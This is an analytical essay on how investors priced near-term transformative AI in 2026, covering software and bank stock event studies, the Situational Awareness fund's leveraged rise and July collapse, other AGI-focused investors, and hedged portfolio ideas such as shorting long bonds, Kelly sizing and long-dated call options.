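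Gong used about 100 earlier trading days to estimate how each share normally moved with the comparison group. The "abnormal" return is the part of the share's return that this pattern doesn't explain. Except in the last row, each return in the table covers three days, starting the day before the event.

| Event | Companies that service old systems | Banks, insurers and payment companies |
|---|---|---|
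| 27 January | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March | 0.0% | −3.1% |
| 24 February, without the day before | −0.9% | +0.3% |

The last row badly weakens the main result. Nearly all of the 6.4% loss came on 23 February, when IBM fell 13.2% and the Citrini story was frightening investors across the market. IBM was one of only eight companies in its group, so its fall alone took about 1.7 points off the average before any adjustment. Gong also focused on the February event partly because it separated the groups most strongly, which makes a striking result more likely.

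Another problem is that the comparison group includes Salesforce, Adobe, Intuit and ServiceNow, which investors were also selling because of AI. The study shows how much worse IBM and its peers did than other threatened companies, so it probably understates the full effect of AI on IBM and its peers. Gong presents the study as exploratory. It suggests that investors distinguish between business models, but it can't show whether they expected a better COBOL tool or AGI.

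### What else should have fallen?

AI can take business from a software company in two ways. Its customers may use AI to write their own programs, or they may lay off staff and need fewer copies of the company's software. Only the second requires AI to replace office workers in large numbers, and investors who expected that soon should have sold much more than software stocks.

Consumer companies would have been an obvious choice. Citrini puts white-collar workers at about half of American employment and about 75% of discretionary spending, which covers things people can do without, such as holidays and restaurant meals. One character in its story loses a $180,000 job and ends up earning $45,000 as a driver, a fall of 75%. If one in ten white-collar workers suffered the same loss and cut this spending in proportion, the total would drop by

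0.75 × 0.10 × 0.75 ≈ 5.6%

Lenders would suffer too, since these workers pay most of America's largest mortgages. Office landlords would have fewer tenants. Private credit funds would lose money on loans to software companies. The table compares some of these expectations with what happened.

| Asset | If AI soon replaced most office workers | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer companies | Customers would spend less | DoorDash fell 6.6% on 23 February |
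| Private credit | Software companies would default | KKR fell 9% on 23 February |
| Safer company bonds | Spreads would rise sharply | Spreads were still below 0.8 points at the end of November |
| Property | Companies would need fewer desks | JPMorgan cut its long-term return forecast by 0.1 points in October |
| Government bonds | Yields would fall, in Citrini's story to 3.2% | The ten-year yield was 4.86% in early November |
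| The whole market | The S&P 500 would fall by 38% by mid-2028 in Citrini's story | The index was up 7% for the year on 5 November |

For one day, 23 February, investors sold the shares that fear of AI would lead them to sell. Only 27% of shares rose that day, according to DePorre (2026). But the fear didn't last in the market as a whole. By November, S&P 500 companies outside the Magnificent Seven were reporting profits 34.7% higher than a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Salesforce earnings will give a status check* (2026).

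Some of these comparisons are more useful than others. The crash in Citrini's scenario comes after October 2026, so a strong market until then fits it quite well. The property forecast covers far more than offices, and economists disagree about whether AGI would raise or lower bond yields. Shares in ordinary employers are also ambiguous evidence, because a company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but its customers become poorer.

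Banks are a cleaner test, because a bank gains nothing from the savings of a company that has just laid off one of its borrowers. Suppose that a bank has $10 of its own money behind every $100 of loans. If 10% of its borrowers default and it loses half of what they owe, the loss is

$100 × 0.10 × 0.50 = $5

or half of the bank's own money. Its shares might fall by about half. The financial companies in Gong's study fell by 3.1% around the report on jobs, compared with the technology group. Even if fear of defaults caused all of that, it would fit a rise of only about six percentage points in the chance of such a disaster. Investors seem to have treated mass unemployment as a tail risk and not as something they expected.

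CrowdStrike's gain supports the same conclusion. It has traditionally charged customers largely by the number of devices it protects, and a company with far fewer office workers would need far fewer laptops. Investors who expected most office workers to lose their jobs would have had some reason to avoid the stock.

### Other reasons to sell software

Software shares were vulnerable partly because investors had expected so much growth. With a 9% discount rate, a company whose profit grows by 6% a year is worth 33 times next year's profit, and one whose profit grows by 1% is worth 12.5 times. If a modest worry about AI leads investors to lower both growth forecasts by two percentage points, the first company loses 40% of its value and the second loses 20%.

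Higher interest rates also lower the share prices of companies whose profits are expected far in the future. In the earlier example, raising the discount rate from 9% to 10% cuts the share price from $100 to $83. Higher rates may have contributed to the falls, but the S&P 500 was flat while software shares lost 20%, so rates can't have been the main cause. They explain the recovery even less well, because software shares rose in September while long-term government bond yields reached their highest level in nearly two decades (Moadel, 2026, *Enterprise Software Stocks Rally as Tech Tape Slides*).

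Crowded selling probably made both the fall and the recovery larger. The Financial Times reports that hedge funds' favourite bet earlier in the year was to hold extra chip shares and few software shares, so many were probably selling software at the same time. Funds that have sold borrowed shares must eventually buy them back, which speeds up a recovery. Some of these sellers expected AGI, including Situational Awareness, which lost money betting against software. But a fund could copy the trade just because it was making money. When chip shares fell sharply in the autumn, large institutions moved money back into software.

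Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Management, told Reuters that the hardest test for software companies could come in the second half of 2027, when new data centres may make AI coding a bigger threat to them.

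## Which funds bet openly on transformative AI, and how have they done?

Situational Awareness, the hedge fund that lost money betting against software, is the best-known fund built on a forecast of AGI. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026 and lost 65% in the third quarter, which left it up 88.5% for the first nine months. Those results depended mainly on demand for AI hardware and on how much the fund borrowed, so they are weak evidence for or against its forecast. A few other investors bet openly on very powerful AI, but together they manage a tiny part of the world's invested money.

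### An essay that became a fund

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, a 165-page essay that called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He based this on extrapolating trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and argued that superintelligence would soon follow once AI could do AI research.

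He also launched a hedge fund of the same name. He said on a podcast, "If AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x" (Goldman 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy*). One client recalled asking him why he hadn't started a venture fund. Aschenbrenner replied that AGI would affect the world economy so much that he could profit fully only in the largest, most easily traded markets. His early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. A spokesperson said he had put almost all of his own wealth into the fund, which is good evidence that he believes what he says.

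*AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) puts the fund's starting size at just over $100 million, while other accounts put it at $225 million. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) lists gains of 67%, 33% and 56% for the last three quarters of that year. Combined with the first-half gain, the 67% second-quarter gain implies a loss of about 12% in the first quarter. The table combines these returns to show how much a client's result depended on when they joined.

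| When a client invested $100 | Value on 30 June 2026 | Value on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $1,644 | $575 |
| Start of July 2025 | $1,118 | $391 |
| Start of 2026 | $539 | $189 |
| Start of July 2026 | $100 | $35 |

The trading firm Jane Street said that July's losses left its stake in the fund flat for the year (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026, *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month*). The fund itself was still up about 80%, so Jane Street had probably added money after some of the gains.

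Aschenbrenner mostly bought companies that supply data centres, because he expected electricity and computing power to run short. At the end of 2025 his largest American holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, according to Goldman's *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies* (2026). He also owned CoreWeave and several Bitcoin miners that were turning their sites into AI data centres. By March 2026 the memory-chip maker SanDisk was his second-largest shareholding, and five companies made up over 76% of the American shares he disclosed, according to SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026). An investor could have bought all five because they expected a few more years of data-centre building, without ever having thought about AGI.

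### How the fund's filings misled people

The fund's 13F filings could have misled a reader into thinking that it had more than doubled its bet on AI. The holdings they listed went from $5.5 billion for December 2025 to $13.7 billion for March 2026, a rise of 148% according to Blarkad's *Situational Awareness LP* (2026).

About $8.5 billion of the total was the face value of put options, which gain value when shares fall. Only about $3.9 billion was in shares, and most of the remaining $1.3 billion was in call options, which gain value when shares rise. The headline total added bets on AI hardware companies to bets against them.

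The face value also exaggerated how much the fund had spent on the puts, because options usually cost much less than the shares they cover. If all the puts cost 5% of their face value, the fund could lose only the roughly $425 million it had paid for them, far less than it had in shares. The filing was also out of date, because managers have 45 days after the end of a quarter to submit one. The crypto news site Bankless pointed out that many of the chip shares Aschenbrenner had bet against had risen sharply since March.

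Press reports on the fund's June filing counted $5.6 billion of Micron, a memory-chip maker, among its largest positions. But 虎嗅网's *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (2026), a summary of Aschenbrenner's November letter to clients, lists Micron among the shares he had bet against. Both could be true because the filing, a 13F, leaves out short positions, so readers couldn't tell whether the fund would gain or lose if Micron's shares rose.

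The September filing showed only $1.58 billion, 92% less than in June, because the fund had sold most of its listed shares and the filing didn't cover its cash or its private stake in Anthropic. On the date of that filing, the fund was up 88.5% for the year. Klotter (2026), in *Nicht schon wieder*, an article from the German investment magazine Börse Online, mistook the drop for a 92% loss in the fund's value in 2026.

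### How borrowing nearly destroyed the fund

Hedge funds borrow from prime brokers, the bank divisions that also handle their trades. A prime broker requires a fund to cover a minimum share of its holdings with its own money. If prices fall too far, the broker makes a margin call, a demand for more cash or collateral, and a fund that has neither must sell holdings.

Situational Awareness borrowed roughly $3 for every $1 of its own capital, according to a Wall Street Journal figure cited in The Next Web's *Situational Awareness ran two auctions at once*. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) puts the figure at $3 to $4. Some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*.

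Suppose a fund has $100 of its own money, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. If the shares fall by 25%, they are worth only the $300 the fund owes, and it has lost all its own money. The table shows what happens if prices instead fall by 10% twice and the lender allows no more than $4 of shares for each $1 of the fund's own money.

| Stage | Shares | Debt | Fund's own capital | Shares per $1 of capital |
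|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $400 | $300 | $100 | $4 |
| Prices fall by 10% | $360 | $300 | $60 | $6 |
| Fund sells $120 of shares | $240 | $180 | $60 | $4 |
| Prices fall by another 10% | $216 | $180 | $36 | $6 |

After the second fall, prices are down 19% in total, the fund has lost 64% of its capital, and it must sell again. A large fund's own sales can cause that second fall. Situational Awareness owned 8.2% of the data-centre company Core Scientific in March, so it couldn't sell quickly without pushing the price down.

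In July 2026 investors began to doubt that AI spending would earn a return, partly because of cheaper Chinese models. SanDisk's shares fell 47% that month, Bloom Energy's 31% and Micron's 29%. At $4 of shares for each $1 of capital, a 30% fall would have cost the fund 120% of its capital. It actually lost 67%, which suggests that its average exposure was closer to twice its capital. It had sold shares as prices fell, and its Anthropic stake had no daily market price.

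The fund's bets against other companies added to its losses. Aschenbrenner had bet on chips and infrastructure and against software, so both sides of the portfolio depended on his view of AI. In July, infrastructure shares fell while some of the software shares he had bet against, such as Adobe, rose. If a fund owns $300 of shares that fall by 20% and has bet against $100 of shares that rise by 10%, it loses $60 on the shares it owns and another $10 on the bet meant to offset such losses.

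Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and bet that it would have to sell. On 29 July the fund offered to sell part of its Anthropic stake at a 20% discount, with a 12-hour deadline. Early the next morning it agreed instead to sell most of its listed portfolio to Citadel, a much larger hedge fund, at about 10% below market prices. Aschenbrenner compared the episode to a bank run and told clients, "We let you down this month", according to Reuters (Sen and Saini, 2026). Semafor likened it to the 2021 collapse of the investment firm Archegos, though this fund, unlike Archegos, repaid its lenders.

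SpotGamma found that by mid-afternoon on 30 July, the main shares the fund had just sold were up 20–27%, while Nvidia was up only 1.9%. Bloom Energy had reported record results, but IREN, a Bitcoin miner with no news that day, rose just as much, so forced selling had probably caused a good part of the earlier fall. Citadel had one of its best months in years, according to The Daily Upside's *Citadel’s Flagship Fund Delivers Standout Gains After Buying Situational’s Distressed Book*. *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that American regulators subpoenaed banks in August about the fund's trading. Such inquiries often end without action.

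### How much money did clients lose?

Estimates of the fund's size vary a lot. The Wall Street Journal put its peak at more than $45 billion. CNBC reported about $24 billion, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*, and the Financial Times reported more than $20 billion. Estimates of what remained after July range from about $10 billion to $15 billion.

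New money could explain the difference. Faisal says the fund had over $4 billion at the start of 2026, and a 439% gain would have turned $4 billion into about $22 billion. To reach $45 billion, clients would have had to add as much as $23 billion, unless that figure includes shares the fund bought with borrowed money.

If $23 billion arrived just before July, the clients who invested it lost about $15 billion, while the original $4 billion was still worth about $7 billion. Clients as a group would have lost about $12 billion, even though the fund was up 80% for the year. The true loss was probably smaller, because some of the new money must have come in earlier and shared in the gains.

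### Was the bet too big even for a believer?

Asked about the collapse, the veteran hedge fund manager Cliff Asness told The Free Press that "You never go full Kelly". He was referring to a formula that John Kelly published in 1956 for choosing the size of a bet. For shares, a common approximation is

long-run growth ≈ L × m − L² × s² ÷ 2

where L is the amount of shares held for each $1 of capital, m is the yearly return expected above the cost of borrowing, and s is the standard deviation of yearly returns. The second term grows with the square of L, so borrowing eventually does more harm than good.

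Suppose an investor is confident enough in AI to expect its suppliers' shares to beat the cost of borrowing by 50 percentage points a year, with a standard deviation of 60%. Without borrowing, their money would grow at about 32% a year. Holding m ÷ s², or about $1.40 of shares per $1 of capital, would give the highest growth rate, 35%. At $4 of shares per $1 of capital, the formula gives −88%, so they would almost certainly be ruined in time even if they were right about the average return. For $4 to be the best choice, they would have to expect the shares to beat the cost of borrowing by 144 percentage points a year. A strong belief in AGI was therefore not enough to justify borrowing $3 for every $1 of capital.

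### October, and the plan to borrow again

The fund stopped borrowing after the sale to Citadel and returned to the stock market in September. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff* reports that by the end of that month the fund held over $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian AI cloud company. Those shares fell by 58% in October. If the fund kept them all, it lost about $255 million, or 2.6% of a $10 billion portfolio. It also held call options on companies such as Nebius, whose shares fell by 35%, but it could lose only what it had paid for the options. The filing doesn't show whether the fund sold anything before the fall.

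The fund's results depend much more on Anthropic, in which it reportedly holds a stake of about $5 billion. If the stake was worth that at November's offer price of $83 a share, it was worth about $7.2 billion on 3 December. The gain of about $2.2 billion would be several times the possible loss on SharonAI.

On 19 November, Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* relayed a Financial Times report that Aschenbrenner had discussed a "Situational Awareness 2.0" with banks and investors. It might borrow again and raise new capital in 2027, though neither plan was final. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) describes a more cautious letter he sent to clients five days later, in which he promised "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never". The fund was closed to new money and was hiring a chief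 risk officer. Aschenbrenner expected to bet against shares again one day, and possibly to borrow, but less than before.

### SoftBank's bet on OpenAI

Masayoshi Son, founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has a longer timetable. In June 2024 he told shareholders that AI 10,000 times smarter than people would arrive within ten years. SoftBank is a listed company rather than a fund, so unhappy investors can sell their shares but can't withdraw their money from the company. It still has to repay its lenders.

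SoftBank controls the chip designer Arm, and its largest AI bet is OpenAI. It had invested about $35 billion in OpenAI by the end of 2025, and in February 2026 it agreed to invest another $30 billion, for a total stake of about 13%. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in December, the stake would be worth roughly $160 billion, or two and a half times its cost. But OpenAI had struggled to find buyers for even $20 billion of shares at that price. SoftBank counts rises in the value of unsold stakes as profit, and OpenAI accounted for much of SoftBank's ¥2.5 trillion profit between July and September 2025.

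SoftBank sold all its shares in Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, for $5.8 billion in October 2025 to help pay for its investment in OpenAI. Anyone judging Son only by his American shares might have taken him for a sceptic. SoftBank had also sold an earlier stake in 2019, before Nvidia became one of the AI boom's biggest winners, even though Son had already been predicting superintelligence for years.

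### ARK and the smaller funds

ARK Invest, the American firm run by Cathie Wood, expects AI, robots and other new technologies to raise world economic growth to around 7% a year by 2030. That is more than twice the IMF's forecast and would double the world economy in about ten years. It is still far below explosive growth, which usually means about 30% a year or more, though some economists use 20%.

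ARK's main fund owns companies such as Tesla, which ARK values largely for its planned driverless taxis. The fund lost about 67% in 2022, when rising interest rates hurt companies whose profits were far in the future, and gained about 68% in 2023. An investor who held it through both years still lost about 45%. ChatGPT came out near the end of the fund's worst year, so the fund's returns have not closely followed progress in AI.

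Value Aligned Research, another AI-focused hedge fund, managed over $3 billion in August 2025, according to TBPN Digest (2025). The power company Vistra was among its three largest holdings, as it was at Situational Awareness. Private hedge funds don't have to publish their returns. Small investors can buy a KraneShares exchange-traded fund whose ticker, AGIX, refers to AGI. It mostly owns large technology companies such as Nvidia, so the ticker is better evidence of what KraneShares thinks will sell than of a forecast about AGI.

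| Investor | Forecast | Main AI bets | Size | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | Superintelligence in 2028 | Memory, power, Anthropic | $10–15 billion after July 2026 | Up 88.5% in January–September 2026 |
| SoftBank | Superintelligence by about 2034 | OpenAI, Arm | About $65 billion committed to OpenAI | Large gains on paper |
| ARK's main fund | World growth of around 7% by 2030 | Tesla and other technology companies | Under $10 billion in late 2025 | Down 67% in 2022, up 68% in 2023 |
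| Value Aligned Research | No public date | Power companies | Over $3 billion in August 2025 | Not public |

These sums total roughly $90 billion, equal to about 0.13% of the more than $70 trillion that the world's regulated investment funds held at the end of 2024. Valuing SoftBank's stake at $160 billion and Situational Awareness at its $45 billion peak raises the percentage to only about 0.3%. Other investors surely expect AGI without saying so publicly, but few have built a fund around the idea.

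### Have the results tested the forecast?

Situational Awareness's gains came from a rush to build data centres, which could have happened whether or not AGI was close. Suppose that someone gave a 20% chance to AGI by 2028, and thought that such a rush was 90% likely if AGI was that close and 60% likely if it wasn't. Seeing the rush should raise their estimate to

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 27%

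The fund's profits add no further evidence, because they came from the same rush. The July collapse is even weaker evidence, since a fund with that much debt could have failed whether or not its thesis was right. The Decoder similarly argues that Aschenbrenner's thesis could be correct even though he got the timing and borrowing wrong.

His published predictions are a better guide to his judgement. Varun quotes the New Yorker's Stephen Witt, who says the 2024 essay correctly predicted that AI spending would rival America's defence budget by 2027, that software companies would struggle, and that AI would outperform people with doctorates at intellectual tasks. Those predictions were bold at the time and make his view of AI more credible, but it is not yet known whether his prediction of AGI is right.

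凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) reports more forecasts from Aschenbrenner's November letter. He expects Claude to automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He also expects AI researchers better than any human by the end of 2027, and superintelligence in 2028. He acknowledges that he assumed the curve behind the Claude forecasts rather than fitting it to data. The fund could still profit from memory-chip makers' success if these forecasts proved wrong.

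## What would a portfolio built for near-term transformative AI hold?

Someone who expects transformative AI soon would probably want AI shares, cheap long-term debt and some cash. The mix depends on how AI arrives and on what the investor does for a living. Funds that already bet on AI mostly hold stakes in data-centre suppliers and AI labs, which would do well in only some scenarios. Economists and forum writers have proposed a wider range of bets, usually adding that they aren't giving investment advice.

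### Six possible futures

The table gives rough judgements of how seven kinds of asset would fare over several years.

| Future | Chips | Power | Labs | Broad shares | Long bonds | Land | Commodities | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth, many competitors | Up | Up | Mixed | Up | Down | Up | Up | Customers get most of the gains, and owners of scarce things get much of the rest |
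| Fast growth, a few winners | Up | Up | Up | Mixed | Unclear | Up | Up | The winners keep their profits and take business from other companies |
| AI replaces workers, little extra growth | Up | Up | Up | Mixed | Up | Down | Mixed | Employers save on wages, but customers spend less and worried people save more |
| State control | Mixed | Mixed | Down | Mixed | Unclear | Mixed | Up | Governments decide who gets the gains, but still need materials |
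| Extinction | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Worthless | Nobody survives to spend the money |
| Slow progress | Down | Down | Down | Down at first | Up | Little change | Down | Companies cut their spending on data centres |

Chips and power do well in the first three futures because every AI company needs them, whichever one wins. An investment in a lab does well only if that lab wins and keeps its profits. The outlook for long bonds is "unclear" when there are only a few winners because economists disagree about whether interest rates on safe assets would rise or fall.

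In January 2024 the investor Daniel Gross, who later ran Safe Superintelligence, published a list of questions about markets after AGI. TBPN Digest's *Daniel Gross's 2024 AGI predictions scored two years later* (2026) judged that chips, power and copper had beaten every other AI trade. This is limited evidence about what such a portfolio should hold, because it covers only two years of data-centre building and ends before the falls of July 2026.

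This kind of investor would lose the most money if AI progress were slow, because their investments in chips, power and AI labs would all fall together. Holding long bonds would reduce the loss, but many people who expect transformative AI want to bet against those bonds.

### Betting that interest rates will rise

In the best-known proposal, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggested that anyone who expected transformative AI soon should bet on a rise in real interest rates. They suggested this because the 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, below the 2.8% their model gives even if nobody expects transformative AI. The model gives 5.9% if people think there is a 45% chance of it by 2043, and a 50% chance within five years would add 13 percentage points.

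The simplest way is to short long-term government bonds, by selling borrowed ones. When yields rise,

fall in price ≈ duration × rise in yield

where duration is roughly the average number of years a bond's owner waits for the money. Chow and colleagues suggest shorting LTPZ, a fund of long-term inflation-protected bonds with a duration of 20 years. If yields rose by three points, the formula gives a fall of 60%. The true fall would be nearer 45%, because bonds become less sensitive as yields rise.

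Investors who don't want to sell short can buy TBF, a fund that bets against ordinary long-term government bonds, or TTT, which triples the bet. TTT resets its bet every day, so it loses money when prices move back and forth. If the bonds rise by 2% one day and return to their old price the next, TTT loses about 0.5%.

The bet has made money so far. By 24 September 2026 the 30-year real yield was about 2.95% (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). By the same formula, that 1.35-point rise would cut LTPZ's price by about 27%. But inflation and government deficits can also raise yields, so the profit doesn't show that anyone expects AGI.

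Waiting costs money, because a short seller must pay the bond's interest to whoever lent the bond. The 30-year government bond yielded about 5.3% on 23 November, according to Dow Jones' *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). If a short seller earns 4% on the cash from the sale and pays a borrowing fee of 0.5%, the position costs 1.8% a year. For a bond with a duration of 15 years, yields must rise by 0.12 percentage points a year to cover that cost.

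Three people with experience in finance disagreed about when to bet against long-term bonds in *How to make money off of AGI ethically* (2023), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Noah Kreutter was already doing so. Will Eden would have waited until fast growth was under way and obvious to everyone. Zvi Mowshowitz warned that interest rates might fall for a few years before rising, and that someone who bet too early would then "have no capital to profit from being right later".

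AI might also lower yields. PIMCO found that a measure of long-term real rates fell by a total of about one percentage point on 43 days since January 2023 when labs released important models, though it rose by about one point over the whole period. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion worried that a central bank might create so much money that ordinary interest rates stopped following real ones. Shorting inflation-protected bonds would reduce that risk, but those bonds trade less and cost more to borrow. Chow and colleagues add that if AI killed everyone overnight, yields would not have time to rise.

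A fixed-rate mortgage is a less risky version of the same bet. Suppose someone borrows $300,000 at 7% and safe savings accounts later pay 15%. By keeping $300,000 in savings instead of repaying the loan, they gain $24,000 a year before tax. The lender can't demand early repayment because rates have risen, and American borrowers can usually refinance if rates fall. But borrowers could lose their homes if they lose their jobs to AI and can't make the payments.

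Chow and colleagues also suggest borrowing to spend now, for example on AI safety research. If someone gives humanity a 50% chance of surviving the next year, a $10 loan at no interest costs them only $5 on average. Unlike a bet against bonds, borrowing works even if other investors never change their minds.

### Shares, land and materials

Eden would start with an index fund rather than try to pick winners, because he expects transformative AI to create profits in places nobody can predict. Kreutter and Mowshowitz would add individual AI companies. Mowshowitz avoided the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC because of the risk of conflict over Taiwan, while Kreutter mostly used options on it, which limited the possible loss.

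Buying a fund because it is labelled "AI" is a poor substitute for choosing shares. The group looked up an iShares AI fund and found that its largest holdings included Meitu, known for its photo-editing apps, and MicroStrategy, known for owning Bitcoin.

Eden also thought raw materials and refining could become a bottleneck before new supply arrived. Kreutter liked property in cheap parts of America, but not in places like New York, where well-paid office workers support prices. The table compares these trades.

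| Bet | Instrument | Cost of waiting | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rates rise | Short sale of long bonds | Interest and fees, less what the cash earns | Yields fall first, or a central bank holds them down |
| Long-term debt becomes cheap | Fixed-rate mortgage | Mortgage interest above what savings earn | The borrower loses their income |
| The whole economy booms | Index fund | Small, since shares usually earn a return anyway | Private companies or customers get the gains |
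| AI needs more hardware | Chip and power shares | Poor returns if the shares already cost too much | Data-centre spending slows |
| Materials run short | Shares in miners and refiners | Weak returns while demand is ordinary | New mines open, or builders need less |
| Land stays scarce | Property in cheap areas | Taxes, repairs and difficulty selling | People leave when jobs disappear |
| Shares jump suddenly | Long-dated call options | The whole price, each time one expires | The jump comes after expiry |
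| Better chances come later | Short-term government bonds | Gains missed on other assets | Prices rise before the investor buys |

A sceptic might reject most of these, because share prices may already reflect hopes for AGI. *How to Invest for a Post-AGI World*, on the blog Of Dollars And Data, makes this argument and favours index funds, which hold plenty of AI shares but would lose less if AGI doesn't arrive. This is a reasonable default for someone with no special knowledge. An investor who wants more AI shares than an index holds must think that other investors underestimate AI, not just that AI will be important.

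### How large should the bet be?

The Kelly rule, which Cliff Asness mentioned after the collapse of Situational Awareness, maximises the long-run growth of wealth. For a bet with two possible outcomes,

share of wealth to bet = p ÷ a − (1 − p) ÷ b

where p is the chance of winning, b is the gain on each dollar if the bet wins, and a is the loss on each dollar if it doesn't. Suppose that an asset will quadruple if transformative AI arrives within some period and lose 40% otherwise. Then b is 3 and a is 0.4. At a 20% chance of transformative AI, the rule gives

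0.2 ÷ 0.4 − 0.8 ÷ 3 ≈ 23%

At 15% the stake falls to 9%, and at 30% it rises to 52%. Below about 12% the investor should buy none, because the asset would lose money on average.

The average return at a 20% chance is 28%, but an investor who staked all their wealth on each of a series of bets like this one would lose about 12% per bet in the long run. Staking 23% each time would grow their wealth by about 2.8% per bet.

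Overestimating the probability can also lead to losses. If the true chance were 10%, an investor who kept betting 23% of their wealth would lose about 3.5% of it per bet. Halving the stake to about 12% protects against this error and slows growth only modestly. If the chance really is 20%, wealth still grows by 2.2% per bet.

The 23% is also the total for all assets that depend on the same event. Someone who put 23% each into chips, power and labs would have 69% of their wealth in what is nearly one bet. Transformative AI will arrive only once, if at all, so nobody can rely on repeated bets to even out their luck. The rule still suits an investor who would be as pleased by a doubling of wealth as hurt by a halving.

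### Shares or options?

In *My simple AGI investment and insurance strategy* (2024), the LessWrong user lc described buying call options that lasted two or three years, mostly on broad funds rather than single companies. Lc thought the professionals who set option prices treated a sudden doubling of the whole market as almost impossible, so they sold these options too cheaply.

A reader posted some prices for QQQ, a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100. QQQ cost $481.48. A call expiring in January 2027 cost $77.40 with a strike (the price at which its owner can buy) of $485, and $8.50 with a strike of $720. Ignoring dividends and taxes, $100 in each would have become:

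| QQQ's price at expiry | QQQ itself | Calls at $485 | Calls at $720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 40% | $60 | $0 | $0 |
| Rises by 30% | $130 | $182 | $0 |
| Doubles | $200 | $618 | $2,858 |
| Quadruples | $400 | $1,862 | $14,187 |

Unlike someone who borrows to buy shares, an option buyer can't lose more than the price paid and never faces a margin call. But options expire, and if AGI arrived a month after expiry and share prices jumped only then, the $720 calls would pay nothing. Even a 50% rise in QQQ before expiry wouldn't quite have covered their cost. Lc answered that share prices might rise years before AI automates much of the economy, as investors see it coming.

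The Kelly rule gives small stakes for bets like this. Under the rule, someone in 2024 who gave QQQ a 5% chance of doubling by January 2027, and treated every other outcome as a total loss, would have put about 1.6% of their wealth into the $720 calls. Losing that stake four times in a row would cost about 6% of their wealth, so a portfolio could hold such options for around a decade at a tolerable cost if their price didn't rise much.

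Lc reported that the options had doubled in value since January but attributed part of the gain to lucky timing, including recent Federal Reserve announcements.

### When is money worth most?

The calculations so far count only investors' savings, not their income from work. Lc wanted the options partly as compensation for the day when "my skills become worthless". In *Hedging the Singularity*, households pay extra for AI shares for the same reason.

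Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings and expects future pay worth $400,000 if transformative AI doesn't arrive. The table applies the Kelly rule to savings and future pay together, using the asset that either quadruples or loses 40%. It assumes the person can't borrow to buy more of it. For comparison, the first row describes a retired person with no future pay.

| Person | Future pay if transformative AI arrives | Lowest chance that justifies buying | Amount to buy at a 10% chance | Amount to buy at a 20% chance |
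|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired person | None | 12% | $0 | $23,000 |
| Worker whose pay AI would halve | $200,000 | 7% | $35,000 | $100,000 |
| Worker whose pay AI would end | None | 3% | $95,000 | $100,000 |
| Employee of an AI company | $1 million | 23% | $0 | $0 |

If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, the asset loses 6% on average, but both threatened workers still have reason to buy it as insurance. The AI company's employee already gains from transformative AI through salary and company shares, so they would do better to own something else.

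These amounts are too high for most people, because the calculation counts pay from future decades as money available now. A worker who loses a job in an ordinary recession needs cash, and AI shares would probably fall at the same time. In *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?*, Todd (2024) recommends building up large savings to protect against falling wages, along with targeted investments and long-term fixed-rate debt.

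Similarly, a donor who funds AI safety might need more money if AI advances quickly, and so might buy assets that would rise in that case. *Philanthropists probably shouldn't mission hedge AI progress* tested this strategy under a range of assumptions. The strategy usually looked worse than a standard portfolio with some leverage.

### Would investors get to keep the gains?

Governments might tax the gains heavily, especially if many voters had lost their jobs. If a government took half of the profit in the earlier example, the asset would gain 150% instead of 300%. Buying it would then make sense only if the chance of that gain were above 21%, so the investor's 23% stake would fall to zero.

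Seizure would be worse, because a one-in-four chance that the asset becomes worthless after transformative AI arrives cuts the stake from 23% to about 6%. Spreading investments across countries might help, and Todd suggests getting citizenship of a country likely to control the wealth that AGI creates. Few people can easily do that, and nobody knows which government would share the wealth.

Listed companies may also fail to capture the gains. Some readers of lc's post argued that AI could help new companies destroy old ones, or that competition could push down profits everywhere. Others replied that listed companies own stakes in the private labs, and that index funds buy new companies once they go public. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 strengthens that reply, although OpenAI remains private. But if all the gains went to customers because of competition, AI shares would be poor insurance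 for workers, who could lose their pay and gain nothing from their shares.

Mowshowitz raised the deepest objection, which is that money may matter little afterwards. Extinction, revolution or extreme abundance could each make a fortune useless, so he would favour investments that pay in futures where wealth still helps. Suppose that someone gives transformative AI a 20% chance but thinks money would be useless in half of those cases. Only the other 10% should count, compared with an 80% chance of no transformative AI:

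0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 11%

That is just below the 12% needed to buy the asset in the earlier example. So a person could be fairly confident about transformative AI and still have no reason to bet on it.

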